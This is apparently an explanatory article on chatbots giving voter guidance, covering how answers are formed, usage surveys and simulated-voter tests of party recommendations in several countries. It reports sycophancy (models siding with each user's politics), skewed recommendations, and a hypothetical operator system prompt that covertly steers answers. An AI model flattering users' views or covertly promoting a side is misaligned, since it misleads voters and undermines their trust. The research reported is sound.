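# AI-generated voter guidance: manipulation, dependence and the limits of neutrality

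## What AI voter guidance is and how an answer is produced

AI voter guidance is any answer from an AI system that helps a person decide how to vote, from an explanation of a tax proposal to the name of a party. It usually comes from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible words. Older websites do part of the same job, such as the Dutch StemWijzer, which has matched voters to parties by a fixed rule since 1998. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts any question in any wording, and nobody outside the company that runs it can fully trace how it produced a given answer. Researchers and regulators have therefore begun to test whether such answers favour some parties and whether voters trust them too much.

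### From polling places to party names

Before California's 2026 primary, Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Claude at first declined. Taylor then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and to help her with strategic options, and it gave her links to voter guides and a description of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a while looked likely to finish in the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

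Taylor's few messages covered much of the range of help a voter can get. The simplest kind is voting logistics: how to register, where the polling place is, and when the deadline falls. Election officials know the correct answers to these questions, so the companies rely on outside sources for them. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws such facts from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles them with state and local officials. Claude shows a banner that links to the same organisation's voter service.

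Even an explanation of a policy, such as what a ballot measure would change and who would pay for it, has to leave something out. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data from April and May 2026, found that nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. A comparison of candidates also requires choosing which issues to include. Voters interviewed for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, had chatbots make tables comparing candidates for governor.

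In matching, the voter states some values and the chatbot looks for the candidate or party closest to those values. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's Republican primary for governor was the most libertarian. It avoided choosing until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state.

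An outright recommendation tells the voter what to do, and it can rest on more than a match between the voter's views and a candidate's. Claude's advice to Taylor was tactical, so it required a goal (keeping Pratt out), some facts about the candidates and a forecast of who was likely to finish in the top two. Taylor supplied the goal and relied on the chatbot for the facts and the forecast.

Chatbots do not firmly separate these kinds of help. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even on explicit request. Yet Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that the models they tested would usually name a party when pressed. Voters also want different help in different contests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people came for information, but that they were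 much more likely to ask for help with the decision itself in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often have little else to go on in those contests.

### How a chatbot forms its answer

Several stages shape a chatbot's answer. Most are finished long before the voter types a question, and each can introduce a bias towards one side.

The developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in large collections of text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that this pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and command of language, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. What the model learns about rent control or Karen Bass depends on what people have written and how often they wrote it, so it can acquire a political tilt at this stage without anyone intending it.

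Commercial developers do not disclose their training data, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three models whose data are public. The researchers drew large samples of documents and had other language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pre-training data. The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting websites, and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with those of the documents. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Eight issues make a small sample, and a correlation does not prove a cause. Still, most of the models showed the resemblance before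 any further training, as one would expect if the text itself were responsible.

A model that has only been pre-trained does not yet answer questions. In Timoneda's example, such a model, asked "What is the capital of France?", may well respond with a similar question about Germany. Developers therefore train it further, a stage they call post-training. In one part of this stage, instruction tuning, they show the model requests paired with good responses. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the highly ranked ones.

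AI companies and the people who rank a model's answers decide what counts as a good political answer. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic calls its version a "constitution"; the raters apply rules like these along with their own judgement. If the rules or the raters lean one way, the model may too. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with whoever is asking, whatever their politics. This tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is called sycophancy.

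Researchers disagree about how much of a model's leaning comes from the training text and how much from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven pairs of models, one before and one after post-training, from laboratories in the United States, France and China. It concludes that geopolitical bias comes in during post-training and that the language of the question can amplify it. This seems to conflict with the findings of Ceron and colleagues, but the two may be compatible. Ceron and colleagues looked mostly at domestic matters such as welfare and the environment, not geopolitics. The most lopsided collection in their study, with about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, was also a post-training dataset. A developer who cleaned up only one of the stages could not be sure the tilt was gone.

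When the voter sends a message, the operator, meaning the company that runs the service, puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the system prompts on Claude.ai include explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation. A system prompt could also serve a partisan purpose. A campaign group that ran its own chatbot could instruct it to mention the rival's tax record whenever housing came up, and a voter who asked about housing would see the answer but not the instruction. Operators may also add a classifier that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, or a filter that changes the model's answer before the user sees it. As Timoneda points out, outsiders usually cannot tell which of these parts is responsible for what they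 observe. Taylor, for example, could not know whether the first refusal she met came from training, from the system prompt or from a filter.

The chatbot then searches for documents and bases its answer on them, a step called retrieval. This matters because a model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, and a candidate may have entered the race after it. Anthropic tested whether two of its models would search the web when asked more than 600 questions about the midterms, and they did so 92% and 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, the voter would get an answer from the model's memory, which might be months out of date.

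Searching adds another problem because the answer then depends on what the search finds. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) assembled pools of search results about the midterms to test AI agents, and one article in them falsely attributed views about the September 11 attacks to the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. A chatbot can summarise such an article accurately and still misinform the voter. Even when the pages are accurate, they may cover some parties or candidates more than others. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) counted which parties and politicians came up in response to neutral prompts before two elections in 2024, and found that search engines mentioned the far right disproportionately, especially in Europe. At the local level, there may simply be more material about some candidates. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University,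 told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. When a West Virginia voter followed by NPR asked ChatGPT about immigration, it listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but said that her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had less detailed material on the subject publicly available.

The last input is whatever the user has revealed, in this conversation or an earlier one. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two signals that can sway an answer, a stated opinion ("I think rents are out of control") and a bare label ("I'm a Republican"). With only a label, the model has to guess the person's views from a stereotype. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users who differed only in their politics asked six systems about abortion, among other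 topics, and OpenAI's model sided with each user in turn. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers filled ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions with statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked about unrelated topics. The answers still shifted with the politics ChatGPT had inferred.

Not all of this is a fault. Taylor wanted advice for someone with progressive aims, and an answer that ignored them would have been useless to her. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" only for answers that mirror a user's viewpoint excessively, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as excessive. It is reasonable to draw the line between values and facts. A chatbot may fit its recommendation to what the voter cares about, but it should give progressives and conservatives the same account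 of what Bass did as mayor.

### Matching by a published rule

A voting advice application, or VAA, is much simpler. It is a questionnaire website that compares a user's answers on political issues with the positions of the parties. StemWijzer presents 30 statements, and the user agrees, disagrees or stays neutral. Smartvote in Switzerland has between 30 and 75 questions, which the candidates have also answered. The user then sees a list of parties or candidates, with the closest match at the top.

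"Closest" has an exact meaning. A common rule measures the distance between the voter and each party like this:

distance to a party = sum over all issues of: weight × |voter's position − party's position|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The weight is how much the issue matters to the voter. A gap of two points adds 2 to the distance if the issue has weight 1, and 10 if it has weight 5. The party with the smallest total is the match. Atkinson and Saproza use the same sum with a minus sign in front to measure congruence, which is how closely a voter's positions agree with a party's. Full agreement gives zero, and the score becomes more negative as disagreements grow.

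In this example, a voter answers three questions about invented issues on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). The voter cares about all three equally, so each weight is 1.

| Issue | Voter | Party A | Gap to A | Party B | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| More money for schools | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Road tolls | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
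| **Distance** | | | **4** | | **3** |

Party B is the match. This may come as a surprise to the voter, who agrees exactly with A on two issues out of three and with B on none. But A is as far away on road tolls as the scale allows, and under this rule that one gap outweighs three small ones. (A rule that simply counts agreements, which *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) also describes, would pick A.)

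A VAA also depends on human choices. Its makers decide which issues count when they write the statements, and they choose the rule. But they nearly always publish their method, so a party that objects can redo the calculation. Van der Burgt, an official at the Dutch data protection regulator, made this comparison to Euronews (2025), saying that voting tools are transparent about how they reach their answers, whereas neither the regulator nor journalists can work out why a chatbot gives the answer it does. Given the three answers in the table, a chatbot might well arrive at party B, but no published rule requires it to.

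In exchange, the voter gets a tool that is much easier to use. VAAs may encourage people to vote, but they mostly attract the young, the educated and the politically interested, who need them least. Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could reach a wider public, because millions of people already have access to one and can tell it in their own words which issues matter to them.

### Influence, bias and reliance

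A few terms for how advice can affect a voter overlap in everyday speech, so narrower definitions are helpful. Suppose a town votes on whether to borrow money for new school buildings, and a resident asks a chatbot about it.

*Persuasion* is any communication that changes a person's attitude or choice. The chatbot persuades the resident if it sets out the case for the loan and the resident finds it convincing and switches from "no" to "yes". This is not necessarily wrong. Candidates and neighbours do the same at every election, and the resident can weigh the argument and answer it.

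*Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its aim or by bypassing the person's reasoning. The chatbot would be manipulating the resident if it left out the loan's tax rise in order to get a "yes", even if all its statements were true. If the operator had secretly instructed the chatbot to promote the loan and it presented its case as neutral information, the resident would judge the answer with a false idea of its purpose. OpenAI says it designs its model to avoid manipulating users and to avoid concealing relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge them, which partly addresses these problems.

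*Political bias* is a systematic tilt towards some parties or views, measured against a stated benchmark. It describes a pattern over many answers, so one lopsided reply about one school loan is weak evidence of it. A chatbot that presented spending proposals more favourably than tax cuts in town after town would be biased, even if nobody had planned it and no voter had changed their mind. Whether a tilt appears can depend on the benchmark. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* compares its counts of mentions with past election results, opinion polls and media attention. A party that has doubled its support since the last election could look over-represented against the old result and about right against the polls.

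*Epistemic dependence* means believing something because a source states it, without knowing the reasons for it or being able to check them. The resident reads that the loan will cost the average household 90 dollars a year and believes it without knowing how to work out the figure. Voters normally depend on newspapers and the official voter pamphlet in the same way. How bad this is depends on how good the source is and whether anyone else is checking it.

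*Over-reliance* is accepting AI output more often, or more fully, than its quality warrants. For example, suppose a chatbot gets local candidates' positions right eight times out of ten. A resident who fills in a ballot based on all ten answers without checking them is over-relying on it.

A voter can rely too much on a chatbot even when its answer is good. In a contest for a judge's seat, for example, a chatbot might find only one short newspaper profile of each candidate, summarise both fairly and say that it found nothing else. A voter who takes this honest, balanced answer for a full account of both careers, and votes on it with great confidence, has still relied on it too much. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR of a related risk, that a chatbot may select what fits the user's existing leaning and so leave the user more confident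 without having learned much about the world. Timing makes the problem worse because many people, as de León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam note, turn to voting tools only days before an election, when they have little time left to reflect.

Over-reliance is also hard to recognise from the voter's conduct alone. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the New York Times report, checked some of Claude's links before he filled in his ballot. Chris Johnson said of his libertarian match: "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct." Whether Johnson trusted ChatGPT too much depends on how good its answer about Raffensperger was, and finding that out would mean going through the candidates' records.

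## How many voters ask AI for guidance: surveys, usage data and interviews

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by researchers at Princeton University, attributes this range to how pollsters ask the question. Records of chatbot conversations give far smaller numbers. In one large sample, users asked whom or what to vote for in about one conversation in 10,000. Much of the gap arises because the records count conversations, while surveys count people.

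### What people tell pollsters

The 8% comes from a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Between 12 and 18 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterms, Pew asked whether they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so the 8% amounts to 15% of chatbot users. The figure is probably low for the campaign as a whole, since it excludes anyone who first consulted a chatbot in the last two weeks.

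*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports what these users wanted from chatbots. Respondents, who could name several purposes, most often wanted to learn candidates' positions (76%), check something they had heard elsewhere (71%) or learn about candidates' lives and careers (65%). Forty percent wanted practical information about registering or voting, and the same share wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of adults, or roughly 8 million people. This estimate is rough because the group included only 427 respondents and had a margin of error of 5.7 points. "Suggestions about how to choose" could also mean anything from a list of issues to consider to a candidate's name.

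The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a larger share two years earlier. It surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, and *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find information directly relevant to their electoral choice. Fewer people had tried chatbots then, so a lower share would be expected. The difference may come from the wording, since someone who looked up immigration policy could be counted in the British survey without thinking of it as election information.

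Some polls ask about intentions instead. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc, a consortium that includes the University of Amsterdam, asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) gives the answers by age:

| Age | Likely | Maybe | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
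| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

Across all ages, one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for guidance. AlgoSoc extrapolates this to 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the electorate would be about 1.3 million. AlgoSoc suspects the true number is higher, because people under-report behaviour that others might disapprove of. This is plausible, given that 69.2% of respondents worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI. But the true number could also be lower, because many people who say they are likely to do something don't do it.

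*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered American voters by the firm Change Research. In the poll, 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. The 15% figure is nearly twice the share Pew found doing so in October, but Change Research recruited people through online adverts and text messages, while Pew draws on a panel of randomly selected adults.

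Age mattered here too, with 21% of voters under 35 expecting to use a chatbot, against 8% of those over 65. Voters of colour were also more likely than white voters to expect to use one (21% against 12%). Only 9% of people who had not decided which party to support for Congress expected to do so. They were also less likely to use each of the other sources, from news articles to candidates' websites. If that held until November, the voters whose choice was least settled were among the least inclined to ask a chatbot.

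In the Change Research poll, 14% of people said AI tools were more accurate about political candidates than the candidates themselves, 36% said the candidates were more accurate, and another 36% said neither was accurate. Younger voters were more trusting, and 31% of those under 35 rated AI at least as accurate as the candidates. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) had already found that about four in ten Americans did not trust election information from ChatGPT. However, general questions like these are a poor guide to what people do with a fluent answer to their own question. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he respected ChatGPT's intelligence, "I guess", but he let it help him choose candidates.

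The 40% estimate from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. It would mean that about four in five chatbot users had asked about an election. Yet in a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, only 13% used chatbots to get news of any kind (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In 2025, Pew had reported that 9% did so often or sometimes and 75% never did (*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). The 40% figure is more plausible if it counts people who asked only once or who read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

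AI summaries in search results reach many more people than chatbots do. Six in ten adults said in a February Pew survey that they read them, and 62% of the voters in the Change Research poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. It is unclear how many political searches produce a summary. A voter who had read one could also sincerely tell a pollster that they had never asked AI about the election.

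### What people type

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in early autumn. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes help with government services. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. In a sample of that size, 0.01% is about 25 conversations, so the last figure is only approximate.

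*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, by the newsletter Free Systems, used data that Anthropic released for April and May. It reported that politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Anthropic's figure of 5.75% is more than ten times as high, probably mostly because Anthropic counted any conversation that touched on politics, while Free Systems counted only those mainly about politics or public records.

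The 3% of Free Systems' political conversations that ended in advice or a recommendation come to about 0.015% of all conversations, or one in 7,000. This is close to Anthropic's 0.01%, but Anthropic counted what users asked for and Free Systems counted what Claude produced. Free Systems would therefore count a voter who asked whom to vote for and received a list of positions as someone who wanted an explanation. That may happen often. When the Princeton researchers had people ask ChatGPT for voting advice just before the midterms, it gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers.

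Records from other companies' chatbots also contain little about elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025 with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and other models. Politics came up in 3.9% of them, mostly in requests for information. In the largest collection, from free ChatGPT services whose users had agreed to publication, the share was 3.3%. Elections and voting made up 4.8% of those political conversations, or about 0.16% of all conversations in the collection. The political share was 18.7% in a collection of chats that people had chosen to share by link, presumably because people share what they find interesting.

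Zu warns that none of the collections is a representative sample of voters or AI users. The count is also somewhat too high, since human coders judged that 23% of the messages the classifier labelled political were not political. Even so, the count fits the observation by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, that few users ever raise any given political topic.

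### From conversations to voters

A tiny share of a chatbot's conversations can involve many voters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users, each of whom holds 100 conversations in the ten weeks before an election. If 15% of them ask about the election in three conversations each, those conversations make up 0.45% of the total but involve 1.5 million people. If 1% of all users ask whom to vote for in one of those three conversations, these requests appear in 0.01% of all conversations but come from 100,000 people.

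| | Users | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| About the election | 1,500,000 (15%) | 4,500,000 (0.45%) |
| Asking whom to vote for | 100,000 (1%) | 100,000 (0.01%) |

Less than half a percent of the conversations are about the election, although about one user in seven has asked about it. Voters ask for a recommendation in one conversation in 10,000, which still amounts to 100,000 voters.

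The 15% in the example is the share of chatbot users that Pew found in October, and the 0.45% is close to Anthropic's 0.51%, so the survey and the company's records can both be right about election use in general. They are harder to reconcile on recommendations. Pew's figures imply that about 6% of chatbot users had sought suggestions on how to choose, six times the share in the example. Pew's wording may explain much of this gap. A person who asked Claude where the candidates stood on rent control, in order to decide between them, could truthfully have said yes to Pew, but Anthropic would not have counted that as asking whom to vote for.

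A count of conversations also gives a long discussion of a ballot the same weight as a single request for a recipe. NPR reports that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list every race, then explained that he usually votes Republican but chooses Democrats or third-party candidates when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

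Usage figures also depend on timing, because people ask more about elections when one is near. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%, from a low base. The rise in November was far larger. On Election Day, according to Anthropic, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the early-autumn week. A September figure therefore leaves out much of the use by people who fill in their ballots at the last moment.

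Claude's users may also differ from other voters. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer used Claude. Americans ask Claude most often for help with work and school tasks, and the more a chatbot is used for these, the smaller the share of its use that is political. Google has published usage data for Gemini, but Free Systems found it too coarse to identify specific political uses.

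Unlike surveys, records of conversations do not depend on anyone's memory or candour, but they rarely show what users did at the polls. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who was willing to upload a blank ballot to Claude, said he would never tell an AI how he had voted.

### What voters bring to the chatbot

Long ballots are a large part of AI's appeal to voters. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor and several less prominent races. He uploaded his ballot, asked Claude which candidates best fitted his values, and narrowed the governor's race to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer. He then asked how to vote strategically and chose Becerra. The whole ballot took less than half an hour. "That's the most informed voting that I have ever done," he said in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Powers estimated that he had spent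 20 hours on research before the previous election and one hour this time.

Voters also told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races, which are for lesser offices and get little news coverage. Anthropic's findings on judicial races and ballot measures are consistent with this. In these contests a party label may be missing or unhelpful, so voters have to tell the chatbot what they want in some other way. In *Use AI This Election*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer prepared for California's June primary by telling Claude his favourite political writers, his support for building more housing and his wariness of government overreach. He argues that AI makes an hour of research on local seats so much faster that people who never bothered with it might start.

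Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked AI which candidates most closely matched his values. He then ran his choices past friends who knew local politics better, and they endorsed his reasoning. Rand knew the source of the answer and had people who could spot a mistake, whereas Siebelink had to trust whatever Claude found on 61 candidates.

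These interviews cannot show how common this is, because the reporters looked for people who had used AI. They probably also over-represent satisfied users. Hain was so pleased that he posted a TikTok video urging others to do the same, while someone who was refused an answer and gave up would have been harder to find. Siebelink felt well informed, but that does not prove he was, and nobody reports having checked Claude's summaries against the candidates' records.

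The interviews also don't show how these people would have voted without a chatbot. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, told the New York Times that it is important to consider the alternative, because most voters will not spend hours in the county clerk's office. Claude replaced many hours of reading for Powers, who had done his own research before, but it may not have replaced any for someone who would otherwise have guessed at the judges or left those lines blank.

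## Which parties chatbots recommend: tests with simulated voters

To find out whether a chatbot's advice favours some parties, researchers need its answers to thousands of comparable requests, which they usually get by simulating voters. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published such tests for the Netherlands, Japan, Denmark, Hungary and Germany. In every country, the chatbots recommended some parties more often than the simulated voters' views justified, but the favoured parties ranged from the Japanese Communist Party to Germany's far-right AfD.

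### How a test works

The researchers first write profiles of voters, which can range from a sex, a region and one opinion to a complete set of answers to a VAA's questionnaire. They then give each profile to a chatbot and ask which party this person should vote for. Often they repeat the request, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Finally, they compare the chatbot's recommendations with an independent benchmark of which party fits the profile. The benchmark may be a VAA's result for the same questionnaire answers, or the party whose positions the researchers copied into the profile.

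The main advantage of simulated voters is that researchers can change one trait at a time. If two profiles differ only in the voter's sex and the chatbot consistently recommends different parties for them, the voter's sex caused the difference. No real voter receives bad advice during the test, and a thousand requests take only a few hours.

The correct share of recommendations for each party depends on the mix of profiles. Suppose a test has ten parties and 100 profiles for each. A chatbot that matched every profile correctly would name each party 10% of the time, whatever the party's real size. If a chatbot named one party for 300 of the 1,000 profiles, or 30%, at least 200 of those recommendations would be wrong. With profiles from a representative survey, the correct shares would be uneven, and 30% might be right.

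### One party for each side

The Dutch data protection authority published the first of these tests eight days before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It gave 1,500 profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's Le Chat, and compared their advice with the results of StemWijzer and a similar website, Kieskompas. According to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) quotes the authority's criticism of a "highly distorted and polarised view" of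 politics.

The profiles did not mirror the electorate, so accurate matching would not have reproduced these two parties' lead in the seat forecasts. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used the same number of profiles for each party in parliament. They give that number as 200, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 1,500, because parliament's fifteen parties would require 3,000. With equal numbers, perfect matching would have put these two parties first in about 13% of cases.

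The chatbots therefore advised many of the other parties' voters to support a different party. They almost never named the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the conservative Protestant SGP or DENK, even for profiles that agreed exactly with one of them. Van der Burgt, the official who praised the transparency of VAAs, told Euronews that it was perhaps unsurprising for a chatbot to pick a party that fits the user's end of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". He said a chatbot can also fail to tell neighbouring parties apart. The "safe choice" explanation doesn't fit JA21, a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage that the chatbots recommended surprisingly often.

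The authority ran a second test before the 2026 municipal elections, in which purely local parties compete with national ones. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post by the email company Beeble and a much weaker source than the authority itself.

Atkinson and Saproza found a similar concentration in Germany, using the views of real people. Their data came from a survey of 6,022 voters held after the 2025 federal election. The respondents had placed themselves on 11-point scales for three issues (taxes against social services, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth) and rated how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these numbers in files of 20 voters, with nothing about anyone's age, class or past vote, and asked it to fill in the party each person should support. Their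 benchmark, which they call the expert model, combines party positions estimated by political scientists with the weighted-distance formula that many VAAs use.

In just over half of cases, the party Gemini recommended was closer to the voter's views than the party the voter had chosen. In about a third, the two parties were the same, and in about 12%, Gemini's recommendation was further from the voter's views. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an issue of maximum importance. The gain was 43% larger for the voters least interested in politics than for those most interested.

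However, it is easy to beat the actual vote on this test, because the score counts only the three issues given to Gemini. Someone who chose the Social Democrats (SPD) for their pension policy, or because of a good local impression, may appear badly matched. The expert model always picks the party with the best score on these issues, so it cannot do worse than the actual vote. Any chatbot that roughly follows the same rule will therefore tend to score better than the voters' own choices.

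Matching the expert model is a harder test, and Gemini agreed with it for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to 19–20% and just under 15% had actually voted for it. Gemini recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to under 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model. Most of the disagreements were between parties on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model matched with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the liberal FDP, and Gemini recommended the SPD to most of those whom the expert model matched with Die Linke.

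Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. The AfD gets a lot of attention and may appear more often in the training data. Gemini may also think the CDU/CSU more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Or it may use a different rule, such as the one political scientists call directional, which favours the party that pushes hardest in the voter's direction. On an immigration scale where 6 is the midpoint and 11 the most restrictive position, take a hypothetical voter and CDU/CSU both at 8 and an AfD at 11. The directional rule would favour the AfD, even though the CDU/CSU holds the same position as the voter.

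| Rule | CDU/CSU | AfD | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between voter and party (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | CDU/CSU |
| Voter's distance from midpoint × party's (higher is better) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 | AfD |

This would explain the surplus of AfD recommendations. But by the same rule, Gemini should recommend Die Linke over the SPD to moderately left-wing voters, and it did the reverse. A preference for bigger parties fits the results on the left better, but it doesn't explain why Gemini moved voters on the right away from the biggest party.

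### Japan and the Communist Party

In Japan, the recommendations leaned towards the far left for many simulated voters, and the researchers looked for a cause in what the models read. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests to five models during the last week before the lower house election of 8 February 2026. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. Each request gave the voter's sex, region and type of area, told the model to search for current news, and asked it to recommend one of eleven parties. Most also gave the voter's opinion on the issue they cared about most. The researchers wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion for each of 12 issues and added a control with no opinion, which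 made 25 versions. Combined with the personal details, these produced 1,100 profiles, which the researchers sent again day after day.

The voter's opinions affected the recommendations far more than personal details did. A single opinion could move a party's share by 50 to 98 percentage points, while the voter's sex moved it by 7 at most. When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) in 41–50% of cases, and the other two models refused more than half the requests. Only GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists more than 2% of the time. The table shows how much each of six left-leaning opinions changed the Communists' share, in percentage points, compared with the control.

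| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok (without X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban company donations to politicians | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the constitution's peace clause | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Shift away from nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 |
| Allow separate surnames in marriage | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
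| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The paper's title is a little too broad. The chatbots recommended the Communists to simulated voters with left-wing views on the constitution, defence and money in politics, but mostly not to those who wanted cheaper food or more foreign workers.

A chatbot can reasonably name the Communists to someone who wants to keep the peace clause, because the party wants to keep it too, but so do other parties. In the answers that the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun collected from the parties, at least one other party shared each of the Communists' left-leaning positions. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, his Free Systems newsletter post on the study, Hall argues that simple matching should have spread the recommendations across several parties. Instead, they were concentrated on one party with about 0.9% of the seats. A matching rule needs some way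 to break ties, and it could do so by always choosing the same party, but it is odd that models from three companies broke so many ties in the same direction.

A few of the results look like clear errors. GPT-5 Mini recommended the Communists 60 percentage points more often to voters who wanted better relations with China, although the party had answered "neither" on that question and the Social Democrats had supported better relations. It also recommended the LDP to most voters who wanted more foreign workers, although the LDP had expressed no preference and three other parties leaned in favor.

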